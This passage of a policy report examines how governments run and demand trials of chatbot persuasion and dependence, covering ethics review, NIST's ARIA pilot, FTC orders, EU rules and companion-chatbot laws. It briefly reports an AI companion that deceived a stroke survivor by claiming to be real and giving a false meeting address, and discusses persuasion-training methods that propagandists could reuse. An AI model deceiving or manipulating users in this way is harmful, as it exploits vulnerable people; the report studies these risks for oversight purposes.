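The regulation sets no limit in minutes or days, so a study's length alone may not determine whether it qualifies for this exemption. Review offices at Yale and Columbia judged the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues exempt, though the published statement doesn't name the category. If the offices used this exemption, they may have considered how brief each political argument was rather than how long the study lasted.

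The possible harm is a greater obstacle. Researchers testing whether a friendly chatbot makes people dependent can hardly tell a board they have no reason to expect a lasting bad effect. They could still get approval through ordinary review, perhaps quickly if the board considers the risk minimal. Review would also let someone outside the team ask what happens to participants who become attached.

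### Who reviews AISI's trials

AISI combines internal review with review by university committees. Its four-week trial went through what Kirk and colleagues call AISI's "Responsible Research Process" and the departmental ethics committee of the Oxford Internet Institute. The university review gives AISI a second opinion from people it doesn't employ.

In describing the trial's methods, Kirk and colleagues don't identify the internal reviewers or say whether any come from outside AISI. Without that information, the public can't judge how strict the reviewers are and has no good reason to treat the process as independent. AISI's staff helped design the trial, and AISI had an interest in its success and approved it through its own process.

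The Oxford committee is independent of AISI's management but has some ties to the research. Four of the trial's seven authors had Oxford affiliations, and two gave contact addresses at the institute whose committee reviewed the trial. This is common in universities, where a departmental committee has the advantage of understanding the methods. But a reviewer may find it awkward to reject a colleague's large, well-funded project.

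The arrangement also depends on having a university partner. If AISI ran a persuasion trial alone, it would generally not need an outside committee's approval unless special rules applied, such as those for NHS patients. The lack of outside approval would pose the greatest risk in a trial that academics had declined to join because it troubled them.

AISI could fix this without spending much. It could appoint a chair and several members from outside government, including someone with clinical experience and someone to represent participants, and publish their names. The committee should have the power to stop a trial and report each year how many proposals it approved, changed and rejected. Some security research would have to stay confidential, but trials in which thousands of people talk to a chatbot about housing or loneliness seldom need secrecy once they are over.

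### Children and people in crisis

Like AISI's four-week trial, most chatbot trials leave out children and include few people in crisis. This protects vulnerable people, but it leaves governments with less evidence about these users, whom they worry about most. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers use AI companions, and mention lawsuits over the deaths of young users.

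Studies that include children face stricter rules. American review boards normally require a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement, and the exemption for benign interventions covers only adults. British researchers also usually seek a parent's consent for children under 16. Requiring parental consent is a sensible safeguard, but it affects who takes part, because teenagers who hide a relationship with a chatbot from their parents are unlikely to ask them for consent.

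Researchers could learn whether attachment to a chatbot harms children without making any child more attached. They could recruit teenagers who already use companion apps and randomly offer half of them a less affectionate version or a daily time limit, while the others carried on as usual. Nobody would be exposed to more of the suspected harm than they had already chosen, and comparing the two groups' sleep, mood and time with friends would show whether the change helped. Because some heavy users might find it distressing to lose a familiar companion, the change should be gradual and easy to reverse.

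For people in crisis, a government could work with the NHS to compare an ordinary chatbot with one that directs users to human help sooner. Everyone in the trial would keep their usual care. Clinicians would need to be on call, and a group independent of the researchers should review the results as they come in and stop the trial if one chatbot's users do clearly worse, as happens in many drug trials. The trial would cost far more per person than an online study of political opinions. If it used a chatbot that patients already rely on, it would also need the cooperation of the company that runs it.

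## What US and EU agencies can run and demand

AISI can run large trials but has to ask AI companies for help. Several agencies in the United States and the European Union can order a company to hand over records, and the EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, but no US or EU agency has published a trial of persuasion, advice or dependence as large as AISI's.

### ARIA, an American programme for testing chatbots on people

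The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, came closest with a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which launched its pilot in May 2024. ML Strategies, a consulting firm, quoted NIST as planning to have "hundreds or even thousands" of people use AI applications over several sessions "under test or control conditions". NIST hoped to learn how often, and for whom, an application did good or harm.

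The pilot was much smaller. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested at three levels. In model testing, each application answered a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it as they might in ordinary life.

NIST chose harmless tasks to stand in for riskier ones. A television guide had to avoid giving away plots, much as another system might have to protect private information. A meal planner had to respect people's diets, and a travel planner had to avoid inventing places. Field testers chatted for as long as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire, which NIST (2025) published with the results. The questions covered whether they trusted the application, whether they could rely on it, and how likely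 they were to cook the meal or take the trip. They resemble those AISI asked in its advice trial, but they record intentions minutes after the conversation. NIST also instructed every field tester to do the same tasks, with no control condition.

NIST combined the testers' answers with the judgements of seven annotators, who between them read 508 conversations. It published risk scores from 0 to 10 for three of the applications:

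| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

In all three examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three levels. The meal planner's 6.30 therefore comes entirely from its answers to eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs. Its field-testing score could have been anything from 0 to 6.30 without changing the result. A cautious regulator might want a worst-case score, but this one can obscure the field-testing results, which are the only evidence from ordinary use.

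The pilot showed why people's own impressions are not enough. Field testers saw less risk than the annotators did in the travel planner (1.67 against 3.06) and the meal planner (2.03 against 3.56), but more in the television guide. When NIST published these scores, 18 months after the launch, it was still working out how to express their uncertainty. Staffing may also have limited the pilot, as the news site Technical.ly reported in 2024 that about 20 people would contribute to ARIA, none of them full-time.

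### CAISI and its narrower mandate

NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's nearest American counterpart. NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Other agencies have changed their vocabulary too. NASA did so because of an executive order of 29 September 2026, according to Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?*, a 2024 page that NASA has since updated.

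The centre's job is to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and test for risks to national security. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the focus. In October 2026, Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with the centre, as reported in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The updates NIST lists for the centre are mostly model evaluations and testing guidance, and none describes a trial of persuasion, advice or dependence.

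CAISI is, however, writing guidance on experiments with people. NIST is accepting comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) until 22 February 2027. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define uplift studies as measuring how AI changes human performance compared with the status quo, usually through a randomised controlled trial. Such a study might test whether a chatbot helps a beginner carry out a laboratory procedure. Staff who learned to run uplift trials could also run persuasion trials, because recruiting people, choosing a control condition and handling attrition are much the same whether the outcome is a laboratory result or an opinion.

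The one part of CAISI's mandate that could cover trials of AI's social effects is "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI systems. Under it, CAISI could plausibly test whether a Chinese chatbot shifts Americans' opinions. A trial of whether an American chatbot makes its users dependent would be much harder to justify. The mandate could change quickly, because the commerce secretary re-established the centre in 2025 without a new law. A House Science Committee bill (2026) would establish the centre in statute and rename it again.

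### Permission to ask ten people a question

An American agency that wants to run a trial has to deal with the Paperwork Reduction Act as well as the Common Rule on ethics. Congress passed the Act in 1980 to limit the time people spend on government forms. It applies when a federal agency puts the same questions to ten or more people outside the government within a year, even if they are volunteers. Nearly every trial described so far would qualify, because participants answer identical questionnaires. The agency then has to take four steps:

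1. It writes the questions and estimates how many hours people will spend answering them.
2. It publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and gives the public 60 days to comment.
3. It revises the plan, sends it to the White House budget office and publishes a second notice, which opens another 30 days of comment.
4. The budget office has 60 days from receiving the plan to decide. Its approval lasts up to three years.

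The two comment periods take 90 days, and the whole process takes six to nine months, according to the government's guide. AISI ran the last two experiments of its largest persuasion trial in March and April 2025. If a US agency had needed new approval between the two, it would have tested April's models in the autumn or later.

Agencies can shorten the wait, most usefully through a *generic clearance*, in which the budget office approves a family of similar studies in advance and then reviews each one only briefly. NIST has had such a clearance for usability studies. An agency could ask for one that covers short conversations with chatbots and standard questions about opinion and mood, with a maximum number of participants. It could then change the model or the topic without repeating the full approval process. Agencies can also request emergency approval, but they would struggle to justify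 it for a routine trial.

The Act still applies when an agency hires a contractor, because the contractor is collecting answers for the agency. It usually doesn't apply to research funded by a grant, provided the agency neither asks for the particular survey nor insists on approving it. This encourages agencies to let universities choose the questions. Congress could also create an exemption, as it did in 2016 for research by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. The NIH is therefore better placed than NIST to start a trial of chatbots and mental health quickly.

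### What the Federal Trade Commission can demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can order companies to file reports for a general study under section 6(b) of its founding Act, without accusing them of anything. On 10 September 2025 it sent such orders, each with dozens of detailed questions, to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about chatbots that act as companions. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs White House approval to put the same questions to ten or more people or companies, including volunteers in a study. The FTC did not need that approval because it sent orders to only seven companies.

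The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave the companies 45 days to reply and covered the period since January 2022. It asked for monthly figures on how long people used each product, including the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles, broken down by age. The 95th percentile is especially useful for studying heavy users. If a service has 10 million users and the 95th percentile is three hours a day, half a million people use it at least that long.

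The companies also had to describe how they checked for harm before and after release, which safeguards they tested, and why they rejected any. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the FTC's demand for research included A/B tests, which are randomised trials in which a company shows different versions of a product to different groups of its users. These tests may well record how long people stayed rather than how they felt, but a regulator could still learn a good deal from one that made a chatbot less affectionate and recorded a fall in use at night.

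The FTC asked only for information that the companies already possessed or controlled, so a company that never measured loneliness doesn't have to start, and one that avoids studying harm has less to hand over. According to PPC Land, the oldest age group in the usage figures is everyone aged 25 and over, so the FTC can't use them to distinguish older adults from 30-year-olds. Scott and Gillibrand (2026), two US senators, urged the FTC to examine the risks to older adults, citing a man with reduced concentration after a stroke whose AI companion assured him it was real and gave him a false address where they could meet.

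The FTC has not yet reported its findings. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told the news service MLex (2026) in June that he expected to publish "sometime next year", and that such studies usually take about five years. He had kept the number of companies small so that the report would not be out of date when it appeared. The companies were cooperating and sending data. Ferguson hoped the report would help Congress and the states, and he wanted to understand the market before bringing cases. The law lets the FTC publish companies' confidential business information only in combined or anonymous form, so readers may not learn which chatbot had the worst figures.

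In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Unlike a 6(b) study, this kind of investigation can end in a binding order. But investigators are looking for broken promises and inadequate safeguards, so the public may learn little from it about how chatbots affect the average user.

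The FTC has one indirect way to make companies run trials, which is to require good evidence for their advertising. In 2013 it ordered POM Wonderful, which sold pomegranate juice, to stop claiming that its products treated or prevented disease unless it had two randomised trials to support the claim. An appeals court upheld the principle in 2015 but reduced the requirement to one trial. A company that advertises its chatbot as a cure for loneliness could face a similar demand, though one that promises only good conversation would not. AISI's four-week trial gives the FTC some reason to be sceptical of claims that a chatbot cures loneliness.

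### The European ban on manipulation

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned companies from selling or using AI systems whose manipulative or deceptive techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the system leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

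A randomised trial is the natural way to prove that a system changed people's decisions, but harm is harder to prove. AISI's chatbots got many people to sign petitions they would not otherwise have signed, but signing a petition about the treatment of pigs, for example, does not significantly harm the signer. A regulator would need a trial that also measured harm, such as money lost in a bad investment or worsening mental health. The regulator would also have to show that the chatbot had used manipulation or deception, since an honest argument can change a decision too.

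National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on AI systems. When one company makes both a chatbot and the model behind it, as OpenAI and Google do, the European Commission's AI Office can supervise the chatbot as well. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the main duties for many "high-risk" AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The ban on manipulation and the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models kept their original dates.

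### How far the AI Office can look inside a model

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer. It can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying or if the office is investigating a serious risk across the EU. The developer must then give access through its programming interface or by other technical means, which can include source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while the British government has no comparable sanction.

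The AI Act does not stop those experts from recruiting volunteers. They could connect a model to a simple chat page, randomly assign people to persuasive or neutral conversations, and repeat much of AISI's work, and the developer would be legally required to cooperate. The AI Office would still need people who could design such a trial. In 2025 it advertised contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, including work on harmful manipulation. AISI's funding for a single year is several times that amount.

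Companies do most of the testing under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess their most capable models for four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyber-attacks and weapons of mass destruction. The code defines harmful manipulation as distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. This definition covers election campaigns well but is a poor fit for one person's attachment to an AI companion, although the code lists public mental health among the other risks a company should consider.

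The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI mentions human uplift studies as one acceptable method, but a company may choose benchmarks or simulated users instead. Meta refused to sign the code. The AI Office could make the code much more useful for studying AI's social effects by asking signatories to check their automated manipulation tests against at least one trial with people.

The AI Act also sets rules for testing high-risk systems in the real world. A company must submit a plan to the national authority, obtain participants' informed consent, let them leave at any time and be able to reverse the system's decisions. A test can last six months and be extended once for up to six more. These are sensible conditions for a chatbot trial, but the rules let companies run tests and don't let agencies order them. Most chatbots also fall outside the high-risk list, though it includes systems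 designed to influence how people vote. The rules would therefore fit a trial of a campaign chatbot better than one of a companion chatbot.

### Platform data for researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a legal right to ask for a company's data, a right that the academics who worked with Meta lacked. Under Article 40, the largest online platforms and search engines must share data with approved researchers who study serious risks to society. A national regulator approves each request. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025 and list A/B test results as an example of data that researchers might request. A company can object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would expose trade secrets or create a security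 risk, but it must then propose an alternative.

The Commission has shown that it will enforce the Act's research provisions. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because X had obstructed researchers' access to public data. The fine came two years after the Commission opened the case, so researchers who are refused data may wait a long time for help.

The duty covers only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated as very large. Some chatbots fall under the Act because they are part of a designated platform. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok, xAI's chatbot. Researchers studying such risks therefore have a good case for requesting data on how people use Grok within X.

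Standalone chatbots are harder to bring under the Act because it was written for platforms and search engines. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold for designation, and in early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. If the Commission designates only the search feature, researchers might get data about people who look up the news but not about people who talk to the same chatbot every night because they are lonely.

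### Could an agency randomise live users?

None of these powers lets an agency order a company to change a chatbot for a random half of its customers:

| Power | Whom an agency or researcher could assign at random |
|---|---|
| ARIA-style field test | Volunteers using a test application |
| FTC's 6(b) order | Nobody, but it can obtain the results of companies' own experiments |
| AI Office's evaluation of a model | Volunteers using the model through a page the experts build |
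| Real-world testing under the AI Act | Consenting users of a high-risk system, if the company chooses to run the test |
| Article 40 of the Digital Services Act | Nobody, but researchers can request results of past experiments |

An agency can learn some of a product's effects without the company's agreement by assigning who uses it. For example, it could recruit people who already use a companion app and pay a random half of them to stop for a month. The trial would show the effects of giving up the app, but not which features cause them, and the heaviest users might refuse the money.

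A company under investigation could also agree to a trial to settle the case. The Digital Services Act lets the Commission make a platform's promises legally binding, and the FTC's settlements often impose detailed duties. This could produce a good trial, but only of a company already under investigation.

American drug law offers a more general model. Since 2007 the Food and Drug Administration has been able to require a company to run a clinical trial of a drug already on sale if there are signs of a serious risk. The agency must first conclude that reports of side effects and observational studies would not be enough to assess that risk. A law on chatbots could similarly have the regulator begin with complaints and usage records, and allow it to require a trial only if these left a serious question about cause and effect.

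The law would have to limit what a regulator could do to people. It should allow trials that make a chatbot less flattering, add a break or cap daily use, but not trials that increase a suspected harm. Users should have to opt in, but the trial could still be large enough. If a service with 10 million users invited all of them and 1% agreed, the trial would have 100,000 people, more than enough to detect a doubling of a 1-in-1,000 risk.

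The company would have to assign users to groups by a method that outsiders can check, and keep the chatbot the same or record every change. Participants would need to answer questionnaires. US law should exempt these questionnaires from the Paperwork Reduction Act, because getting approval under the Act could take longer than the trial. An ethics committee independent of both the company and the regulator should be able to stop the trial, and independent analysts should publish the results by a fixed date.

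American companies would probably challenge such a law in court, arguing that an order to change what a chatbot says interferes with free speech. A time limit or a reminder to take a break would be easier to defend than an order to make the chatbot colder, so a legislature might start with those.

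## What the UK institute publishes and withholds

The public would gain little from a legal power to run or demand trials if nobody outside the agency saw the results. AISI has run many trials, so its record is the best available guide to what a government will publish.

The persuasion trial with 76,977 participants is the easiest to follow from start to finish. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded their plans on the Open Science Framework, a public website for research plans and data. The conversations ran from 4 December 2024 to 12 May 2025. In July the researchers posted a preprint, which had not yet passed peer review. *Science* published the article on 4 December 2025, and AISI published a summary for general readers the same day.

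By then, developers had released successors to every family of models in the trial:

| Models in the trial | Successor on sale or free to download by December 2025 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
| Grok-3 | Grok 4 (July 2025) |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 | Llama 4 (April 2025) |
| Qwen 1.5 | Qwen 3 (April 2025) |

Anyone can still download the Llama and Qwen models and test them again. But OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, the month the preprint appeared, so other researchers had almost no chance to repeat that part of the trial.

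The findings changed very little between the July preprint and the December article in *Science*. In the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effect, the estimated effect on people who had initially disagreed fell from 26.5 points to 26.1, and the share of inaccurate claims rose from 29.7% to 30.0%. The article also discusses the trial's limitations, including its unrepresentative sample, at more length.

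The time the AI Security Institute takes to publish results has varied. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a post the institute dates to 30 September 2025, appeared nearly 15 months after the general election whose voters it had surveyed. The results of the petition experiments came out in April 2026, a month after the second experiment.

### What outsiders can check

Hackenburg and colleagues released their analysis code and aggregated data for the persuasion trial, along with the list of political issues and the full instructions for the eight persuasion strategies and the fact-checking model. The accepted version of their paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), is free to read. Another team can use this material to recalculate the results and try the same strategies on a newer model.

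The researchers withheld the raw conversations to protect participants' privacy. Outsiders can check the average accuracy scores, but they cannot reread the claims that an AI model scored to see whether it was too lenient towards one chatbot.

In their data statement, the researchers don't mention the models they trained. They could not have handed over the most important one, the reward model, because it was on OpenAI's computers. If OpenAI deletes it, nobody will be able to test it again.

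### How much the files would help a propagandist

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that unscrupulous groups could use their training methods to spread radical ideologies or stir up unrest in a rival country. A few sentences earlier, they suggest a way to strengthen the method. Their reward model chose among replies that all followed the same strategy, and they expect it would do better if it could choose among several. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg also publicized the finding that small, freely available models can match the persuasiveness of much larger commercial ones.

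*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues) discusses how widely AI developers should share their findings, methods and models. In persuasion research, reporting a finding can reveal almost all of the method. Telling a chatbot to concentrate on facts and evidence made it more persuasive. The gain was about as large as the reward model's with open-weight models, and far larger with commercial ones. Anyone who has read the main result can write that instruction, so AISI could have kept it from propagandists only by withholding the result from all readers.

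The conversations are more sensitive, because a hostile group could use them, with participants' ratings, to train its own reward model. At the £3 per conversation assumed earlier, collecting as many as the researchers used would cost about £170,000. Most lone activists couldn't afford that, but any intelligence agency could, and both would still need an audience.

There is still a serious argument for releasing everything. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justified the institute partly by the need for publicly accountable evaluations. Outsiders who had the conversations could score the claims again or train software to recognise manipulation. However, participants had explained their political views in their own words, and a colleague or relative could sometimes recognise them even with their names deleted. AISI also couldn't take the files back if someone misused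 them.

At the other extreme, AISI could publish only summaries. Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, says in *Our norms* that it limits sensitive information to as few people as is practical. In its summary of the persuasion trial, AISI credits large gains to "post-training on validated examples of persuasive conversations". Most readers would take this to mean training a model to imitate successful conversations, but the gain came from the reward model. The summary also leaves out the finding that most of the effect had disappeared after a month. Without the full article, the public would not know either fact.

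A staged release is probably the best compromise. AISI would publish the article, code and instructions immediately, and let approved researchers read the conversations in a secure facility. It would keep any persuasive model it had trained but let outsiders test it under supervision. The risk is that AISI would choose who could check its work, which it could avoid by using an independent archive. *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research*, guidance written for the British government by Blumenau, Nila and Rigterink, mentions repositories that already restrict access to trained and accredited researchers. AISI would also need a deadline for answering requests, because if permission took a year, the models would have changed again by then.

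### Which government rules apply

The British government's publication protocol for social research, which Government Social Research last updated in May 2022, applies to departments that conduct or commission such research. Agencies and other public bodies at arm's length from ministers are encouraged to follow it but don't have to.

The protocol appears to cover AISI because the institute is part of a government department, although official pages disagree about which one. GOV.UK lists the AI Security Institute under the Cabinet Office, while the institute's own website describes it as a directorate of the science department. AISI would have a weak case for exemption on the grounds that its trials are computer science rather than social research, because the government's chief scientific adviser signed up to the protocol on behalf of government scientists and engineers, according to the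 Government Office for Science's *Improving the transparency of scientific evidence* (2022). Hackenburg and colleagues mention preregistration and ethics approval when describing their methods, but not the protocol.

The 2022 version requires departments to publish research plans in advance, and the persuasion trial's plan was published this way. The previous version, Government Social Research's *Publishing research and analysis in government* (2015), gives more detail on timing and exceptions. Departments normally had 12 weeks to publish after agreeing a final draft, or longer if the research was going to an academic journal. They could withhold research that threatened national security or was of poor quality. Ministers could see findings at any stage, and a department could publish them alongside a policy announcement, but nobody was to alter, withhold or delay them for political reasons.

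The 12-week limit starts only when the department agrees a final draft, so it never applies if the department doesn't agree one. A member of the public could request the results under freedom of information law, but the department can refuse if it can show that it intends to publish them, even if it hasn't set a date.

The government enforces its rules on evaluations more firmly. Departments must list every planned, current and completed evaluation on a public register, which holds more than 1,400 completed ones. If a department doesn't, the Evaluation Task Force's *Guidance on using the Evaluation Registry* (2024) provides for complaints to the statistics regulator and to the Treasury teams that control spending. But the register is for evaluations of government policies and programmes, so AISI probably doesn't have to list a trial of whether GPT-4o changes people's opinions.

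AISI's uncertain place in government also affects who would deal with a complaint. Under the UK government's *Implementing the Concordat to Support Research Integrity within government*, each department should name a senior official responsible for research integrity. In September 2025 the list of these officials included some at the Cabinet Office but nobody at the science department. None of the annual integrity statements listed there since 2022 came from the science department either. The UK Committee on Research Integrity's *Review of annual statements on research integrity* (2025) noted that statements from other departments were missing too.

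### Elections and companies

In the weeks before an election, British officials avoid announcements that could affect the campaign, or appear to affect it. The 2015 protocol allowed a department to publish late because of an election, provided it recorded that reason. But research on how chatbots influence voters is most useful just before people vote. AISI could announce its publication dates months ahead, so that nobody could reasonably accuse it of timing a result to help one party.

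Restrictions on announcements also don't settle whether a trial should pause during a campaign. AISI's last persuasion experiment began in April 2025 and ended on 12 May, so it probably overlapped with the English local elections on 1 May. If so, government-funded chatbots were arguing with thousands of adults about subjects such as tax and immigration while some of those adults were deciding how to vote. The conversations were spread across hundreds of issues and both sides of politics, so they are very unlikely to have changed a result. A losing candidate might still object, and AISI could easily have waited two weeks.

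According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI shares its evaluation findings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. This can get a fault fixed quickly, but a company may learn about a problem long before its customers do. Blumenau and colleagues accept commercial sensitivity as a reason not to publish detailed plans early. In such cases, they suggest leaving a dated copy of the plans with the Evaluation Task Force, a government unit outside the research team. AISI could do this for trials of unreleased models, which would protect a company's secrets and prevent anyone from changing the planned analysis unnoticed.

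### Results that never appear

A trial that finds no effect, or whose result is awkward for a minister, is easy to leave unpublished. AISI has published several disappointing results, such as the lack of any detectable emotional benefit from its friendlier chatbots, so it doesn't publish only dramatic findings.

Public records don't show how many preregistered studies the AI Security Institute (AISI) never published. In its review of two years' work, AISI counts "dozens of empirical studies". Its main papers, on persuasion, petitions, expert persuaders, personal advice, attachment and political knowledge, contain fewer than 20 experiments and surveys in total. The others may be small pilots, security work or papers still in progress, and AISI may count studies differently. Searching for preregistrations would not settle the question, because the Open Science Framework lets researchers keep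 a plan private for up to four years.

Earlier inquiries offer little guidance on research that civil servants do themselves. *Missing Evidence* (2016), an inquiry into unpublished government research, covered only work by outside contractors, partly because routinely publishing in-house research would mean separating the findings from advice to ministers. AISI works closely with policymakers, so there is a real risk that an unwelcome result could appear only in a private briefing.

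Readers can compare a trial's plan with its results if the researchers label which analyses they planned, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. In their planned analysis, which combined all the models, a tenfold increase in computing was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion. They decided only later to analyse open-weight and commercial models separately. The finding that size made no reliable difference among commercial models comes from this unplanned analysis, so it deserves more caution than the combined figure.

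### A minimum record for every trial

AISI could prevent most of these problems with a short public record for each trial, whether or not a journal accepts the paper. The persuasion trial already meets most of the requirements:

| What AISI should record | What the persuasion trial published |
|---|---|
| Exact version of each model | Release dates for both versions of GPT-4o, but not for GPT-4.5 or Grok-3 |
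| Full instructions to the models | Yes |
| How and when people were recruited, and how many took part | Yes |
| Exclusions, and dropout in each arm | Yes, with a check on whether dropout changed the results |
| All outcomes, including those that showed no effect | Several null results, including those for storytelling and imitation training |
| Changes to the original plan | Labels separating planned from unplanned analyses |
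| Funding and conflicts of interest | Yes: the science department and a Leverhulme Trust fellowship, with no conflicts declared |
| Any company's right to see, delay or change the results | Not mentioned |
| What AISI is withholding, why, and when it will reconsider | Conversations withheld for privacy, with no date for reconsidering |

The entry on companies' rights matters even when the answer is "none", because without it readers have to guess whether the companies had a say. In the persuasion trial they probably had none, since anyone could download or pay to use the models. The entry will matter more once AISI starts running trials on models that a company has lent it.

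AISI should publish the plan and the company's rights before the first participant joins. If a trial is too sensitive for that, AISI could disclose only that the trial exists and give the details to an outside body. It should publish the results within 12 weeks of the last planned measurement, even if they fill only two pages and a journal article comes later. The persuasion preprint would have met that deadline.

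## How evidence reached the rules on companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are a good test of whether lawmakers use published trials, because several governments wrote rules for these chatbots just as the first large trials of attachment were appearing. New York adopted its law in May 2025, while AISI's four-week trial was still running.

### What each government requires

New York's law has applied since 5 November 2025 and California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) since 1 January 2026. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. SB 243 lets people who have been harmed sue for at least $1,000 per violation. It also requires companies to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services.

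Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

British ministers gained powers over chatbots from two Acts that became law at the end of April 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, but the main duties are still plans. In July, the government said in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) that it would make chatbots impose breaks on under-18s, and promised further regulations within a year. The latest step, described in the UK government's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for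 AI chatbots* (2026), is a consultation that opened on 8 December and closes on 26 January 2027. The government proposes to extend the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content, such as content encouraging suicide, to standalone chatbots that the Act does not cover. The consultation does not deal with users' attachment to chatbots.

| Rule | Reminder that the chatbot is a machine | Breaks and time limits | Crisis response | Minors |
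|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | For everyone, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | None | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help | No separate rules |
| California, SB 243 | When a reasonable person could be misled; every three hours for known minors | Break reminder for known minors every three hours | Publish and follow a protocol | Measures against sexually explicit material |
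| California, SB 1119 | | Time limits for minors | Alert parents; build in mental health resources | The whole law protects minors |
| China, draft of December 2025 | For everyone, and again at signs of dependence | Reminder after two hours of continuous use | A human takes over if a user talks of suicide | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship |
| Britain, planned | | Compulsory breaks for under-18s, length undecided | "Stronger action" on harmful mental health advice | No access to chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content |

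### The evidence behind each duty

The large trials give little reason to think that reminding people that they are talking to a machine prevents dependence. Everyone in AISI's four-week trial knew this, yet their distress at parting from the chatbot grew. Reminders could also have a drawback, since Tomaino's experiment suggests that labelling a chatbot as an AI may make it more persuasive.

The duty to remind users that they are talking to an AI is easier to defend as a matter of honesty than as a way to reduce dependence. Scott and Gillibrand told the FTC about a man whose AI companion assured him it was real. A reminder might have corrected his false belief. A legislature can decide that people are entitled to know what they are talking to, whatever the effect on their well-being, but it needs evidence to claim that the reminder also makes them less dependent.

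**Breaks.** In both AISI's trial and the one by OpenAI and MIT, people used the chatbot for only minutes a day, so neither trial shows what happens when somebody is interrupted after three hours. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology supports its plan for breaks with responses to a public consultation. For example, 59% of the 16- to 21-year-olds who responded wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations. They chose to respond, so they may not represent their age group, and their answers don't show whether such restrictions would work. The department cites no trial of breaks and plans to settle their length and frequency with experts.

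The same document contains better evidence on social media. The government assigned around 300 teenagers to a 15-minute daily limit on each app, complete removal of the apps, an overnight curfew or no restriction, and interviewed them and their parents before and after four weeks. Families reported better sleep and concentration, though some teenagers felt left out. If the groups were equal, each had about 75 teenagers, enough to reliably detect only large differences. Families who knew they were trying a restriction may also have expected it to help. Still, the government learned that families could live with a curfew, and it could have run a similar pilot with chatbots at little cost.

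Lawmakers relied mainly on deaths as evidence for crisis protocols. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, campaigned for SB 243. SB 1119 is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, as Lecher reports. None of the large trials described so far tested a crisis protocol, and no ethics committee would let researchers withhold help from suicidal people to create a control group.

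Companies could compare two protocols for responding to users at risk of suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It could show half of these users a helpline number, offer the other half a direct connection to a person, and count how many in each group reached help.

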